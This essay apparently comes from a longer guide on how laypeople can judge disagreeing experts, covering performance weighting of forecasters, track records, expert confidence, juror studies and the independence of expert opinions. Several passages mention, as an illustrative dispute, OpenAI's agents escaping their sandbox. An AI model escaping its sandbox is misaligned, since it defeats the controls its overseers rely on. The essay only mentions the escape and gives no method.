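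The organiser then gives each expert two scores. The first, statistical accuracy, is the probability that a perfectly calibrated person would do at least as badly by chance. If three of ten true values fall outside an expert's 90% ranges, the expert may just have been unlucky, since a calibrated person would do this badly or worse about 7% of the time. If seven fall outside, luck is not a plausible explanation, because the probability is only about 1 in 110,000. The second score, informativeness, is higher for narrower ranges, so experts cannot do well just by giving enormous ranges.

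An expert's weight is the product of the two scores, and experts whose statistical accuracy is below a cut-off get no weight. For example, an expert with a statistical accuracy of 0.5 and an informativeness of 1 would count ten times as much as one with scores of 0.025 and 2. The organiser uses these weights to average the experts' answers to the questions that matter.

Cooke scores each expert's answers as a set because adding up separate Brier scores can hide poor calibration. Someone who gives every coin toss a 50% chance of heads gets an average score of 0.25 whether heads comes up in 50 of 100 tosses or in all of them.

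The results give good reason to test experts. Colson and Cooke, in *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts*, report that fewer than a third of the experts in 33 studies were statistically accurate. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, randomly shuffled answers among the members of each panel to simulate panels in which nobody had lasting skill. The real panels differed from the shuffled ones far more than chance would allow, so luck alone doesn't explain the differences between experts.

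It is less clear how much the weights improve on a simple average, which counts every expert equally. The weights did better in 32 of the 33 studies, but they were judged on the same questions used to set them. A fairer test sets the weights with about 80% of the test questions and judges them on the rest. On this test, the weights did better in 26 of the 33 studies, and in 42 of 49 when Cooke and colleagues added newer ones.

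The weighted answers did better overall because they were more informative. They were slightly less statistically accurate than the simple average, with a mean score of 0.43 against 0.54. In some studies the simple average did better, and in one, called San Diego, it did so however many questions the researchers used to set the weights.

Earlier tests by other researchers gave mixed results. Robert Clemen found that performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily have been chance. Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage in 28 studies but none when they extended the analysis to 40. These researchers left out one question at a time, used the rest to set the weights, and checked the prediction for the omitted question.

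Colson and Cooke argue that this procedure is biased against performance weights. Suppose one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of heads, another gives it 20%, and it lands heads and tails equally often. The experts deserve equal weight, which gives a combined forecast of 50%. But if the researcher leaves out one tail, the remaining tosses contain an extra head. The first expert then gets four times the weight of the second, and the combined chance of tails falls to 32%. The researcher then tests this forecast on the omitted tail. The objection is sound, though Cooke invented the weighting method and took part in both of the favourable reviews.

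In *Weighting and aggregating expert ecological judgments*, Hemming, Hanea and colleagues (2020) tried the method on forecasts about the Great Barrier Reef. They found that it can improve on equal weighting, but concluded that nobody can guarantee this in advance and that decision-makers have to judge whether it is worth the effort.

Much of that effort goes into the test questions. They should draw on the same knowledge as the real questions and be neither easy to guess nor impossibly hard. Hemming and colleagues recommend that at least two people who know the subject review them. General-knowledge quizzes are not a substitute, since early research found that they did not predict how well experts answered questions in their own field. A patient or juror therefore could not run such a test alone, but a government department could, and citizens could ask whether it had.

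### Changing the weights after every answer

When the same experts forecast repeatedly, a listener can combine their forecasts instead of choosing one expert. Herrmann (2022), in *Prediction with expert advice applied to the problem of prediction*, proposes doing this with a method from machine learning. The listener takes a weighted average of the forecasts and, after each outcome, reduces the weight of the experts who did badly.

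The experts start with equal weights. After each question, the listener multiplies each expert's weight by exp(−η × loss), where exp is the exponential function, the loss measures how wrong the expert was from 0 to 1, and η is a positive number that sets how quickly the weights fall. Suppose one expert gave an event a 90% chance, another gave it 40%, and it happened. If the loss is the distance from the truth, their losses are 0.1 and 0.6. With η at 0.24, the first expert's share of the total weight rises from 50% to about 53%. After 20 questions with the same gap in losses, that share would be about 92%.

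The method is attractive because it guarantees a limit on how far the listener can fall behind the best expert. If the listener chooses η well, the total loss from following the weighted average of N experts over T questions is at most √(T × ln N / 2) more than the best expert's, where ln is the natural logarithm. This assumes a suitable measure of loss, such as the distance used above. For 100 questions, the limit is √(100 × 0.693 / 2), or about 5.9, with two experts, and rises only to about 10.7 with ten. It holds for any sequence of events, even one chosen to fool the listener, and the listener doesn't need to know in advance which expert is better.

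The guarantee is much less useful for a short series. Over five questions with two experts, the extra loss could be as high as 1.3 out of a possible 5. The guarantee is also only relative to the best expert available, so if all the experts are bad, the listener's forecasts may be bad too.

In practice the method needs a long run of similar questions, a forecast from every expert before each outcome, and outcomes that the listener can check. Researchers have used it to forecast wind speeds and the progression of disease, but a patient choosing between two operations has only one decision to make. Herrmann notes another difficulty for governments, whose decisions can change the events they are trying to predict. If a government acts on a forecast of house prices, it may never learn how prices would have changed otherwise.

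### When everyone follows the early winners

Relying on track records can also make them less useful. Alice Huang's *Track Records* shows this with a computer model of a scientific community in which everyone can see everyone else's complete record.

The simulated scientists try to work out how often a biased coin lands heads. In each round, they toss the coin once and update their beliefs, some more accurately than others. They also consider the opinions of colleagues who have best predicted past tosses. The most selective listen only to the top 5%, and the least selective to the top half. The scientists also differ in how much weight they give these opinions relative to their own evidence.

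Huang ran the model 600 times, for 100 rounds each, and compared it with a version in which the scientists ranked one another but ignored one another's opinions. The scientists who listened were less accurate on average, although one would expect listening to the best predictors to help. The most respected among them were also much less often the most accurate.

In the first few rounds, some scientists with mistaken views have good records by chance, and others adopt those views. Soon everyone believes much the same thing, so it is hard to tell them apart even by a long record. If the coin lands heads 70% of the time, the expected Brier scores of forecasters who say 70% and 72% differ by only 0.0004. By the standard used above for the two experts, it would take more than 16,000 tosses to tell these forecasters apart.

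Waiting 50 rounds before listening to anyone helped the scientists a great deal, and their accuracy rose sharply once they began to listen. Having half of them choose at random whom to listen to helped a little. Huang points out that real scientists often cannot wait, because experiments are expensive and reviewers expect them to take account of well-known results.

The model leaves out most of what scientists do, and Huang warns against reading too much into it. A similar model by Bruner and Holman gave a much more hopeful result, partly because its members learned more slowly whom to trust and saw results only from those they had consulted. Everyone in Huang's model is also a researcher, whereas a patient who copies a doctor does not usually change what other doctors think. But outsiders often judge experts by their standing among colleagues, and in Huang's model that standing could be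 a poor guide even though the colleagues had perfect information. An outsider should therefore give more weight to forecasts that experts made independently, before hearing what the leading figures thought.

### Slow, disputed and missing feedback

Many important claims cannot be checked in time to help anyone choose an expert. A listener can check the same person's short-term forecasts instead, as long as they call for similar knowledge. But someone who is good at predicting next year's election may have no special insight into the next fifty years. The IARPA questions covered events less than a year ahead, so the superforecasters' success is weak evidence about very long-term forecasts.

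Feedback can also be missing because nobody sees what would have happened otherwise. A patient who recovers after an operation might have recovered without it. A health official who warns of an epidemic may persuade people to stay at home, and then appear to have been wrong when few fall ill. In such cases a listener needs results from comparable people or places that did not follow the advice.

In other cases everyone sees the outcome but the experts disagree about what it means, as Hinton and LeCun do about the escape of OpenAI's agents. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that opponents agree in advance which results would count against each side, and stake their reputations on them. Hinton and LeCun could do this by naming events that one expects within two years and the other does not, and agreeing who will judge whether they have happened. A listener could learn something from the results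 about how well each understands AI systems, but much less about the chance of extinction.

Judging a track record fairly also means allowing for how hard the questions were. Huang notes that a top scientist may have a poor record because they are interested only in extremely hard problems. Similarly, a surgeon who accepts the sickest patients may have more patients die than a worse surgeon who turns such cases away. Comparing the two surgeons fairly requires data on how ill their patients were, which a hospital may have but a patient usually will not.

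Willaime (2015), in *Le problème du novice et des deux experts en épistémologie sociale*, asks what to make of experts who are often wrong for good reasons, or often right by luck. He imagines a French politician who must decide whether to support leaving the euro, with advice from two economists. In 2008, one predicted five years of growth in Europe and the other foresaw the crisis. Willaime says the politician should prefer the second if the rest of their records show the same pattern. The rest of their records matter because the crisis tested only one forecast from each economist, and the first may have reasoned well from the evidence available at the time.

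## Judging arguments and manner

A listener who cannot find out how often two experts have been right can usually still hear or read their arguments, and jurors have little else to go on. Goldman lists arguments first among his five sources of evidence, but he doubts that novices can often use them in the obvious way, by working out which is better.

### Convinced by the argument or by the arguer

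In what Goldman calls direct argumentative justification, a novice accepts an expert's conclusion because the novice has good reason to believe the premises and sees that they strongly support it. In indirect argumentative justification, the novice instead notices how well an expert argues, infers that this expert probably knows more than the opponent, and concludes that the expert is more likely to be right.

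Direct justification is hard for a novice to get because many of an expert's premises are esoteric. The novice may not understand the technical vocabulary, or may understand a statement but have no way to check it. Even a novice who accepted every premise would struggle to tell how strongly the premises support the conclusion, and would not know which missing facts might undermine it.

Finding an argument convincing is a poor substitute for these checks. Grundmann notes that laypeople often find true scientific theories completely counterintuitive. *Non experts* (Pérez-González and Jiménez-Buedo, 2023) draws on a review of the evidence by Hugo Mercier, who found that strong arguments can persuade people even of unwelcome conclusions, but that people more readily accept claims that fit what they already believe. Someone who knows little about a field may have only unreliable beliefs to test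 a claim against.

Goldman's main example of indirect justification is a debate in which one expert offers a rebuttal to every piece of evidence her opponent presents, while the opponent never rebuts hers. The novice cannot tell whether her rebuttals are sound. But greater knowledge on her part would explain the difference, so Goldman thinks the novice may treat it as an inconclusive sign that she knows more. He calls her advantage in the debate dialectical superiority, by which he means more than debating skill.

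Grundmann doubts that this sign has much weight, because a quack might do as well as a real expert in such a debate, or better. The listener could count only good rebuttals, but would then need to be an expert to recognise them.

This objection is strong when the debate is live. Making an argument takes much less time than answering one, so a speaker who makes twenty will leave an honest opponent with most of them unanswered. An expert may also have other reasons for not replying. Physicists ignored Joseph Weber's 1996 paper, so anyone who counted unanswered arguments would have sided with him. Dialectical superiority is better evidence in a written exchange that both experts have agreed to take part in, because both have time to look things up and neither can win by talking faster.

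### What a listener can check

Anyone can check an argument for contradictions, including double standards. Suppose a doctor dismisses a trial that found a drug harmful, saying that 40 patients are too few, then recommends the drug because of a trial with 30. A listener needs no medical knowledge to see that something is wrong. Consistency is much weaker evidence that an expert is right, because a false theory can also be consistent.

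Many arguments also contain exoteric premises, which non-experts can check, such as what a report concluded or when something happened. For example, anyone who looked up the original paper could have seen that Anthony Brink's quotation about AZT was misleading. A single misleading quotation is a good reason to stop taking the speaker's other premises on trust, though it doesn't make the conclusion false.

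Premises that a non-expert can check (exoteric premises) seldom settle a dispute by themselves. Hinton and LeCun both accept that OpenAI's agents escaped their sandbox, but they disagree about what the escape shows, and an outsider cannot easily judge who is right about that.

A listener can also see whether an expert answers the best objection to their view. The listener may not know which objection is best, but the expert's opponent will. In *How to Spot Real Expertise*, a list of 12 signs, Greenberg and Travis M. (2024) recommend experts who present the strongest version of the opposing case before criticising it. They argue that this takes deeper knowledge than attacking a weak version. The opponent can tell the listener whether the summary is fair, but a fair summary doesn't show that the expert's reply is correct.

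Finally, the listener can ask what would change the expert's mind. Greenberg and Travis M. count past changes of mind as a good sign, since it is hard to become an expert without sometimes being wrong. An expert who names a specific result gives the listener something to look for later. If an expert says nothing could change their mind, their confidence probably does not depend on the evidence, so the listener can learn little from it about how good the evidence is. The question works best on claims that are still in doubt, since an astronomer might reasonably struggle to think of a realistic discovery that would show the Earth is flat.

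These checks are better at exposing bad arguments than at identifying true conclusions. An expert can pass all of them and still be wrong because an instrument was faulty or the argument omits a crucial study, and only someone who knows the field is likely to notice.

### Stated confidence

People pay a lot of attention to how sure an expert sounds. *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers* (Price and Stone, 2004) reports three experiments in which college students compared two fictional financial advisers who estimated the chances that various stocks would rise. One adviser was reasonably well calibrated, while the other gave more extreme probabilities than the results justified.

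Wake Forest University's *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors* (2001) reports that two thirds of the students said they would rather hire the overconfident adviser, although the advisers were similarly accurate in judging 24 stocks. In one experiment, the adviser's confidence also affected how many correct predictions the students thought they had seen. Price and Stone call the assumption that confident people know more the "confidence heuristic".

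People have some reason to assume that a confident adviser is accurate. Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) note in *Cheap talk and credibility* that confidence and accuracy often go together when people express the confidence they feel, although the link can be weak or absent. The assumption becomes dangerous when an adviser gains by sounding sure.

Not everyone takes confidence as a sign of expertise. Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, gave people a short test of whether they reflect before answering. Those who scored low took high confidence as a sign of expertise, while those who scored high tended to take it as a sign of incompetence, unless the situation seemed very predictable. People also saw more expertise in advisers whose confidence varied from one prediction to the next. This is a sensible cue, since some questions are harder than others,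 but an adviser who knows about it can easily fake it.

Overconfidence can damage an adviser's reputation once people discover it. In *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*, Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007) asked people to judge a confident and an unconfident witness to a car accident. The confident witness seemed more credible at first. But according to the British Psychological Society, participants found the unconfident one more credible after learning that both witnesses had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day. MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney (2008) also found in two more experiments that credibility depended on whether a witness's confidence matched their accuracy.

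Sah and colleagues tested this by asking 184 people, mostly students, to guess the weights of ten strangers from photographs. Better guesses improved their chances of winning a $100 prize. Each participant had an adviser whose confidence averaged either 95% or 30%, and who was either right or wrong about all of the first five photographs. Participants learned the true weight after each of those five. Accurate advisers gained from being confident, but participants gave low credibility ratings to confident advisers who were repeatedly wrong.

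In a second study, Sah and colleagues withheld the true weights or made participants pay for information about the adviser's accuracy. Confident advisers had more influence whether or not they were accurate. Participants were less interested in buying the information when the adviser was more confident, so they were least likely to check the advisers who could mislead them most. Outside the laboratory, such information is usually missing or takes work to find, so listeners should look harder for a track record when an expert sounds very sure.

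### Posture, voice and coaching

People are slower to punish overconfidence when an expert expresses it without words. In *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?*, Tenney, Meikle and colleagues (2019) asked 444 people to choose between a confident partner and a cautious one for a task that involved guessing emotions from photographs of faces. Their joint score would affect their chances of winning $50.

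Half the participants read statements in which the candidates predicted how well they had done in a practice round. The others watched short videos in which the candidates only talked about their backgrounds. The confident candidate stretched his arms across the neighbouring chairs and spoke firmly, while the cautious one leaned forward, looked down and spoke softly. After participants chose, the researchers told them that both candidates had scored below average and let them choose again. The researchers later repeated the experiment with 201 people and a different task. The table shows how many chose the confident candidate.

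| Experiment | How candidates showed confidence | Before learning the scores | After learning the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Written statement | 68% | 40% |
| Original | Posture and voice | 69% | 67% |
| Repeat | Written statement | 59% | 36% |
| Repeat | Posture and voice | 69% | 66% |

Tenney and colleagues attribute this to what they call plausible deniability. A claim to have done better than most people can be checked against a score, but a relaxed posture can't, because it doesn't correspond to any particular score. The candidates in the videos had made no claim about their scores, so it was reasonable not to accuse them of exaggerating. But participants had no good reason to keep preferring the confident candidate, who had done just as badly as the other. In a later experiment, people lost credibility for confident behaviour when it was clearly tied to a claim that could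 turn out false. A listener can create the same conditions by asking an impressive speaker to say how sure they are, preferably in numbers.

Goldman mentions quick, smooth replies as a further sign of knowledge, since an expert who answers at once may have already thought the objection through. He considers this sign much weaker than dialectical superiority, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can seem better informed than they are.

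The legal scholar Scott Brewer goes further, Goldman reports, arguing that demeanour is an especially untrustworthy guide where people pay high prices for it. He has in mind the sophists, who taught rhetoric for money in ancient Greece, and courts in which each side hires its own experts. A lawyer can choose a witness for their manner and rehearse the testimony with them. If the witness seems calm and authoritative, the juror may learn only that the lawyer chose and prepared well. Manner may be slightly more informative when nobody has had a reason or a chance to rehearse, such as when a colleague hesitates over an unexpected question, though even then the hesitation could be a sign of care.

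### Credentials and jargon in the courtroom

Experiments with mock jurors show what people rely on when they cannot follow an argument. Cooper, Bennett and Sukel (1996), in *Complex Scientific Testimony*, showed 54 people from the Princeton area a one-hour video of a trial. A worker claimed that polychlorinated biphenyls (PCBs), a group of industrial chemicals, had given him cancer. Each side had its own scientist testify.

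The researchers varied the credentials and language of the worker's expert. He had either prestigious degrees and 45 published articles on cancer, or degrees from obscure institutions and far fewer publications. He described diseases of the liver and immune system either in ordinary words or with terms such as "hepatomegaly" and "lymphoid atrophy". Four graduate students in molecular biology judged that both versions contained equivalent information.

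| Worker's expert | Jurors who sided with the worker | Average estimate of the probability that PCBs caused the cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Strong credentials, technical language | 91% | 96% |
| Modest credentials, technical language | 64% | 49% |
| Strong credentials, plain language | 64% | 53% |
| Modest credentials, plain language | 83% | 70% |

Jurors believed the expert with strong credentials much more than the one with modest credentials when the language was technical. They tended to prefer the expert with modest credentials when the language was plain, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

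The verdicts are weaker evidence than they look. Cooper and colleagues report a highly significant difference between the first two groups, but these had only 12 and 16 jurors. With groups that small, their test gives about an 18% probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least this large. The gap in the jurors' probability estimates is more convincing.

The company's expert always had strong credentials and always used technical language, so in the first group the two experts were evenly matched on both. Even if it is sensible to rely on credentials when testimony is too hard to follow, credentials gave these jurors no reason to be 96% sure that the worker's expert was right.

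Jurors also use experts' pay as a shortcut. *The hired gun effect*, a later set of three experiments by Cooper and Neuhaus (2000), found that people neither liked nor believed experts who testified often for high fees, especially when the testimony was complex. Distrusting such experts is more reasonable than trusting technical language, but it does not help jurors choose between experts when both sides pay their witnesses well.

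In a larger experiment, *Individual versus group decision making* (Salerno, Bottoms and Peter-Hagene, 2017) used a version of the same case to test whether jurors could recognise bad research. In the experiment, 192 students listened to a recorded trial and then deliberated in 32 juries of six. One expert described a sound study of PCBs in rats. The other described a study that had no control group, gave the rats unrealistic doses and had not been peer reviewed. The experts had similar credentials and fees.

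All the jurors heard lawyers attack both experts' qualifications and pay. Half also heard a lawyer point out the flaws in the weaker study. After deliberating, the jurors who had heard about the flaws rated the weaker expert's credibility at an average of 3.5 out of 6, compared with 4.4 from the other jurors. They rated the stronger expert slightly higher than the others did (5.1 against 4.8), so hearing about the flaws had not just made them cynical about experts in general.

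The effect on verdicts was smaller. Jurors rated their confidence in the verdict that the better study supported on a 22-point scale. Those who heard about the flaws averaged 17.5, and the others averaged 16.5. Only 13 of the 32 juries agreed on that verdict within half an hour. This fits the view in the Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court* that cross-examination and opposing experts only sometimes help jurors see flaws in research.

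Jurors who favoured the better study were better at winning over their juries when more of their comments about the experts were about things like credentials and pay, even though the two experts hardly differed in these. Such comments might be just as persuasive in support of the wrong expert.

The most useful lesson for a listener is to ask each expert for the most serious flaw in the other's evidence. Noticing that a study has no control group takes training, but understanding why that matters takes much less once somebody has pointed it out. The listener can then check the study to see whether the criticism is true.

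### Whether real experts explain things clearly

According to a popular rule, people who really understand a subject can explain it clearly. Greenberg and Travis M. support it with remarks by two philosophers. Daniel Dennett said that if he cannot explain something he is doing to bright undergraduates, he does not really understand it. John Searle said that in general, "if you can't say it clearly you don't understand it yourself."

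Even if Dennett and Searle are right, someone who explains something clearly may not understand it. Grundmann notes that people have successfully taught astrology, phrenology and alchemy to pupils who then applied what they had learned and taught it to others. A listener can tell whether a lesson was easy to follow, but not whether it gave them knowledge or only the impression of it.

The rule also fails in the other direction, because some experts teach badly. Grundmann says that an expert may be unable to teach, and imagines a logician who writes proofs in a private notation that nobody else can read. Greenberg and Travis M. concede that not every expert can explain things well, but still consider clarity a sign of expertise.

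Experiments on clarity mostly measure how listeners react, so they offer little evidence on whether clear explainers are right more often. Testing that would mean comparing how clearly experts explain things with how accurate they are. In the study by Cooper and colleagues, plain language seemed to help the expert with modest credentials and hurt the one with strong credentials, although the content was the same in both versions. The jurors were therefore not simply trusting whoever was easier to understand.

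Clear explanations can also make people too sure of their own judgement. Lisa Scharrer and colleagues (2017), in *When science becomes too easy*, had laypeople read science articles written either for the public or for experts. After reading the articles for the public, people agreed more with the claims, were more confident in their assessment of them, and seemed less aware of how much they depended on experts. The researchers call this the easiness effect. Popular articles usually leave out complications that would matter to a specialist, so readers may not realise how much they need to know to judge the claim.

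Asking experts to explain themselves plainly is still worthwhile because it gives the listener more to check. A claim made in jargon may turn out, once restated, to be one that anyone could look up.

### Ranking the signs

A listener with little to go on except what two experts say could use these signs in the following order, starting with the hardest to fake:

1. Ask both experts what result would change their minds, and when it might appear. Pretenders who name a realistic result risk being publicly wrong, and those who refuse have revealed something too.
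2. Look up the premises that anyone can check, especially quotations and descriptions of studies. Pretenders can choose true ones, but this limits what they can say.
3. Ask each expert to reply in writing to the objection that the opponent considers strongest, and ask the opponent whether the reply describes it fairly. A pretender would have to know the other side's case well.
4. Look for contradictions and double standards. A careful pretender can avoid them.
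5. Give a little weight to clear explanations, admissions of ignorance and confidence that varies with the question. Anyone who has read a list of such signs can imitate them, and AI systems can now supply the clear wording.
6. Ignore posture, voice, speed and jargon, at least when the speaker has had a reason to rehearse.

The order is based on how hard each sign would be for a pretender to fake, not on an experiment. Few people will have the time or access to do all of this. But a patient whose doctors disagree can ask each one what test result would make them recommend the other treatment, and whether anyone has done that test.

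## Counting the experts and combining the evidence

A patient whose two doctors still disagree might ask several more and go with the majority. Goldman counts the agreement of other experts among his five sources of evidence, but he argues that relying on numbers alone can be misleading. He imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Anyone who already knows the guru's opinion learns nothing more by hearing a thousand followers repeat it. Similarly, hearing a rumour several times doesn't make it more credible if everyone who repeats it got it from the same person.

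### What a second opinion adds

Goldman makes this precise with likelihood ratios. A likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. If an expert endorses 60% of the true claims in a field and 30% of the false ones, the expert's endorsement has a likelihood ratio of 2.

A listener states their existing opinion as odds and multiplies those odds by the ratio. Someone who thinks a claim is as likely true as false starts with odds of 1 to 1. After one endorsement with a ratio of 2, the odds are 2 to 1, which is a probability of 67%.

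If a second expert agrees, the combined ratio is:

P(X and Y | H) / P(X and Y | not H) = [P(X | H) / P(X | not H)] × [P(Y | X and H) / P(Y | X and not H)]

H is the claim, X and Y are the two experts' endorsements of it, and the vertical bar means "given". The first fraction on the right is the first expert's ratio. The second is how much more likely the second expert is to agree with the first when the claim is true than when it is false.

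A blind follower always agrees with the first expert, whether the claim is true or false, so the second fraction is 1 and the odds stay the same. The odds also stay the same if someone follows the first expert only 40% of the time, as long as that rate doesn't depend on whether the claim is true. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector". The table shows how much different second experts add to a first expert whose ratio is 2.

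| Second expert | Further ratio | Combined odds | Probability that the claim is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follower | 1 | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| Partly independent | 1.5 | 3 to 1 | 75% |
| Independent | 2 | 4 to 1 | 80% |

If a second expert, partly independent of the first, backs 90% of the true claims the first endorses and 60% of the false ones, the second endorsement multiplies the odds that a claim is true by a further 1.5.

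Two experts are independent in the sense that matters here, called conditional independence, if their opinions are linked only through the truth. They may still agree most of the time. Barnett points out in *Belief Dependence* that two people who are each right five times in six must agree at least two thirds of the time, even if they have never met. Frequent agreement is therefore not a sign of copying, and shared mistakes are much better evidence of it.

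A small group of experts can outweigh a larger one whose members repeat each other. Suppose three independent experts say that a claim is true and ten say it is false, each with a ratio of 2, but nine of the ten repeat what their leader says. The three multiply the odds in favour of the claim by 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. The ten count only as much as their leader, so together they halve the odds, and the combined evidence favours the claim by 4 to 1. If all 13 had been independent, the evidence would have been 128 to 1 against it.

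According to Goldman, a second expert can be at least partly independent of the first in two ways. The second expert may reach the conclusion without relying on the first, for example by running a separate experiment. Or the second expert may listen to the first expert's reasons, look for objections, and agree only after answering them.

Even imperfect checking of this second kind is valuable. In one of Barnett's examples, Chad copies Beth's answer in a logic exam but looks it over first, with a 50% chance of catching a mistake. If Beth is right five times in six, the odds that her answer is correct are 5 to 1. If Chad never changes a correct answer, his agreement doubles those odds to 10 to 1, a probability of about 91%.

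### Followers who choose their leaders well

What David Coady calls Goldman's non-independence principle states that a listener who has already considered one person's opinion should give no extra weight to the agreement of people who depend entirely on that person. Coady argues that this is not true in general, because followers may be good at choosing whom to follow.

Alves and Posselt's *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas* explains the objection with Coady's example of a weather forecaster. Sensible people who trust the forecaster may know the forecaster's record. They could be good judges of meteorologists even if they are bad at meteorology, in which case their trust is a reason to believe the forecast. Alexandra's (2014) review of Coady's book *What to Believe Now* applies the argument to global warming. Even if most climate scientists had taken their view from a few colleagues,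 they would be well placed to know which colleagues deserved their trust.

For example, suppose the chance of rain is 50%, and a listener thinks a forecaster is equally likely to be good (right 90% of the time) or useless (right 50% of the time). If the forecaster predicts rain, the probability of rain rises to 70%. Then a neighbour repeats the forecast. The neighbour never looks at the sky but knows something about forecasters, and repeats 80% of what good ones say and 20% of what useless ones say. The listener should now be 80% sure that the forecaster is good and 82% sure that it will rain.

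Coady is therefore right that someone who relies entirely on another person can add evidence, but Goldman's formula gives the same 82%. A true forecast of rain is more likely to have come from a good forecaster, so the neighbour repeats 59% of the true ones and only 30% of the false ones, which makes the neighbour's further ratio almost 2. Coady's objection refutes the simpler rule that complete dependence makes an opinion worthless, but not Goldman's formula.

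Barnett explains that in such cases the follower contributes his judgment of the expert's reliability. Suppose Chad checks how reliable Beth is before the exam and decides to copy her. His good opinion of her is a reason to trust her answer even if he falls ill and never sits the exam. Once a listener knows that Chad thinks well of Beth, his copying her adds no further evidence. Similarly, a listener who already knows a forecaster's record learns little from how many people trust the forecaster because of it.

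Opinions can also be dependent even when nobody has copied anyone else. Barnett imagines that Dawn can tell the sex of a chicken from its head movements, while millions of other people tell from the way it struts. Both methods are 90% reliable, and nobody misapplies them. If Dawn says that a chicken is female and the millions say that it is male, an onlooker should consider the two answers equally likely, because the millions have in effect run one test.

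Barnett proposes that an opinion adds nothing if a listener could have predicted it with certainty from the opinions already known. This is a useful test before counting another expert, but an unpredictable opinion can also add nothing. If Chad copies Beth's answer but reverses it whenever he rolls a six on a die, nobody can be sure what he will write, yet his answer adds no evidence about the problem beyond Beth's.

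### Whether to presume independence

Listeners often know nothing about how the experts in a field influence one another. The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that such listeners may presume the experts are independent until they have a reason to doubt it. He based this on a general principle that people may treat a factor as irrelevant to a probability if they know nothing about how the two are related. On this view, these listeners could just count the experts.

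Goldman replied that listeners do know something about those links. Even when two experts in a field have not influenced each other, a third person or group has very often influenced both, and a novice can know this without knowing who it was.

Goldman's reply is the better guide, because presuming independence can make a listener far too confident. Ten independent experts, each with a likelihood ratio of 2, would raise even odds to 1,024 to 1. If each expert after the first added a ratio of only 1.1, the ten would raise them to about 4.7 to 1, or 82%. In that case, a listener who followed Pollock's presumption would be nearly certain when the evidence supported only 82%.

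Goldman thinks a novice may reasonably expect scientists to be partly independent, rather than presume that they merely follow one another, because they tend to criticise one another's views. Near-unanimity among them can therefore be good evidence for the view they share. When the two sides are closer in size, he thinks a novice often has no strong reason to prefer the majority, because the smaller side may be more reliable or more independent.

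### How to look for independence

Outsiders can rarely observe how experts formed their opinions, but they can often find out what the experts have in common, most importantly whether they relied on the same data. Ten articles that cite the same study are mostly evidence that the study persuaded people. In the AZT case, the four placebo-controlled trials were separate evidence about the drug, but the official bodies that endorsed it had probably read many of the same trials. Their agreement was still useful as a check on how to interpret the trials. Agreement between AI models raises a similar problem, since they may have learned from much the same text.

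Experts who use different methods are less likely to make the same mistake. A blood test and a scan can both be wrong, but usually for different reasons, so a patient learns more when the two tests agree than when two doctors agree about the same scan.

Funders and countries are easy to look up. If a company paid for every study that supports its product, a listener should treat the studies as partly dependent, even if different laboratories ran them. Regulators in different countries answer to different governments, but they may all have relied on the manufacturer's data.

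A record of experts criticising one another is a good sign that they would speak up if they saw a mistake. Non-experts can look for failed attempts to repeat a colleague's experiment, published corrections, and committee votes that were not unanimous. *Value of independence between experts* supports this approach, arguing that groups are less likely to accept a false hypothesis when they examine it from a wider range of critical viewpoints, and that statistical independence alone does not make a group more reliable. A lack of argument on one question means less, since nobody would expect astronomers to argue about whether the Earth is round.

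It also helps to find out how many of the people counted have worked with the evidence. In *Reliability of Testimonial Norms in Scientific Communities*, Mayo-Wilson (2013) modelled scientists who could share data only within their own specialty and had to take other specialists' conclusions on trust. The reliability of rules such as "believe what most experts seem to believe" depended strongly on how often people misunderstood one another and how much they communicated across specialties. The "most scientists" in a headline may include both specialists and people who have only heard what the specialists think.

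Signature lists are especially hard to interpret. When 400 scientists joined Hinton in calling for a global body to contain AI, some had no doubt studied the danger for years, while others may have signed partly because he did. The list also leaves out everyone who disagreed. A private survey of specialists would be better evidence of how opinion is divided.

### Combining the checks without counting anything twice

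Credentials, reputation and consensus are all forms of agreement by other experts. Someone who treats a professor's degree, her prizes and her colleagues' agreement as three separate reasons to trust her may be counting one community's opinion three times.

To avoid this, a listener can use each check to judge either how large an expert's ratio is or how much the expert adds to what others have already said.

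The best evidence for the size of the ratio is a track record. An expert who has been right on 80% of similar yes-or-no questions, both when the answer was yes and when it was no, has a ratio of 80 / 20 = 4. If the record is long enough, the expert's degree should hardly change the ratio, because the degree mattered mainly as a sign that the expert would be right. Without a record, the listener has to guess the ratio from credentials, experience and the quality of the arguments.

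Conflicts of interest bring the ratio closer to 1. Suppose a sponsor's money leads the same expert to say yes in half of all cases, whatever the evidence, and the expert answers honestly in the rest. The expert then says yes to 90% of true claims and 60% of false ones, so the ratio for a yes falls from 4 to 1.5. A no keeps its full weight, because the expert says no only when answering honestly. An expert who always said yes would have a ratio of 1, which leaves the odds unchanged.

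A consensus counts as the opinions of additional experts, and each opinion adds evidence only to the extent that it was formed independently of the others. If experts settled the dispute long ago and their agreement rests on good evidence, the consensus can outweigh everything else.

Suppose a patient with a bad knee starts with even odds on whether surgery or physiotherapy is better. A surgeon who earns money from operations recommends surgery, and the patient gives this advice a ratio of 1.5. A national guideline recommends physiotherapy, with a ratio of 3. The patient's family doctor also recommends physiotherapy. Her advice alone would deserve a ratio of 4, but she says she nearly always follows the guideline, so the patient gives it only 1.3. The odds in favour of physiotherapy are 3 × 1.3 / 1.5 = 2.6 to 1, or 72%. Counting the family doctor's advice in full would have given 8 to 1,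 or 89%.

The ratios in such a calculation are guesses, and changing them shows which ones matter. If the surgeon's advice deserved a ratio of 3, the probability that physiotherapy is better would fall from 72% to about 57%, so the patient would learn a lot by asking a second surgeon, one who would not be paid for the operation.

### How far to defer

A listener may do all of this and still think the experts are wrong. *In defence of epistemic modesty* (Lewis, 2017) argues that in virtually all cases people should believe whatever an idealised consensus of experts implies. This consensus is based on the experts' opinions after allowing for how competent, biased and independent they are. Lewis argues that a person's own impression should count no more than that of one other equally well-informed person.

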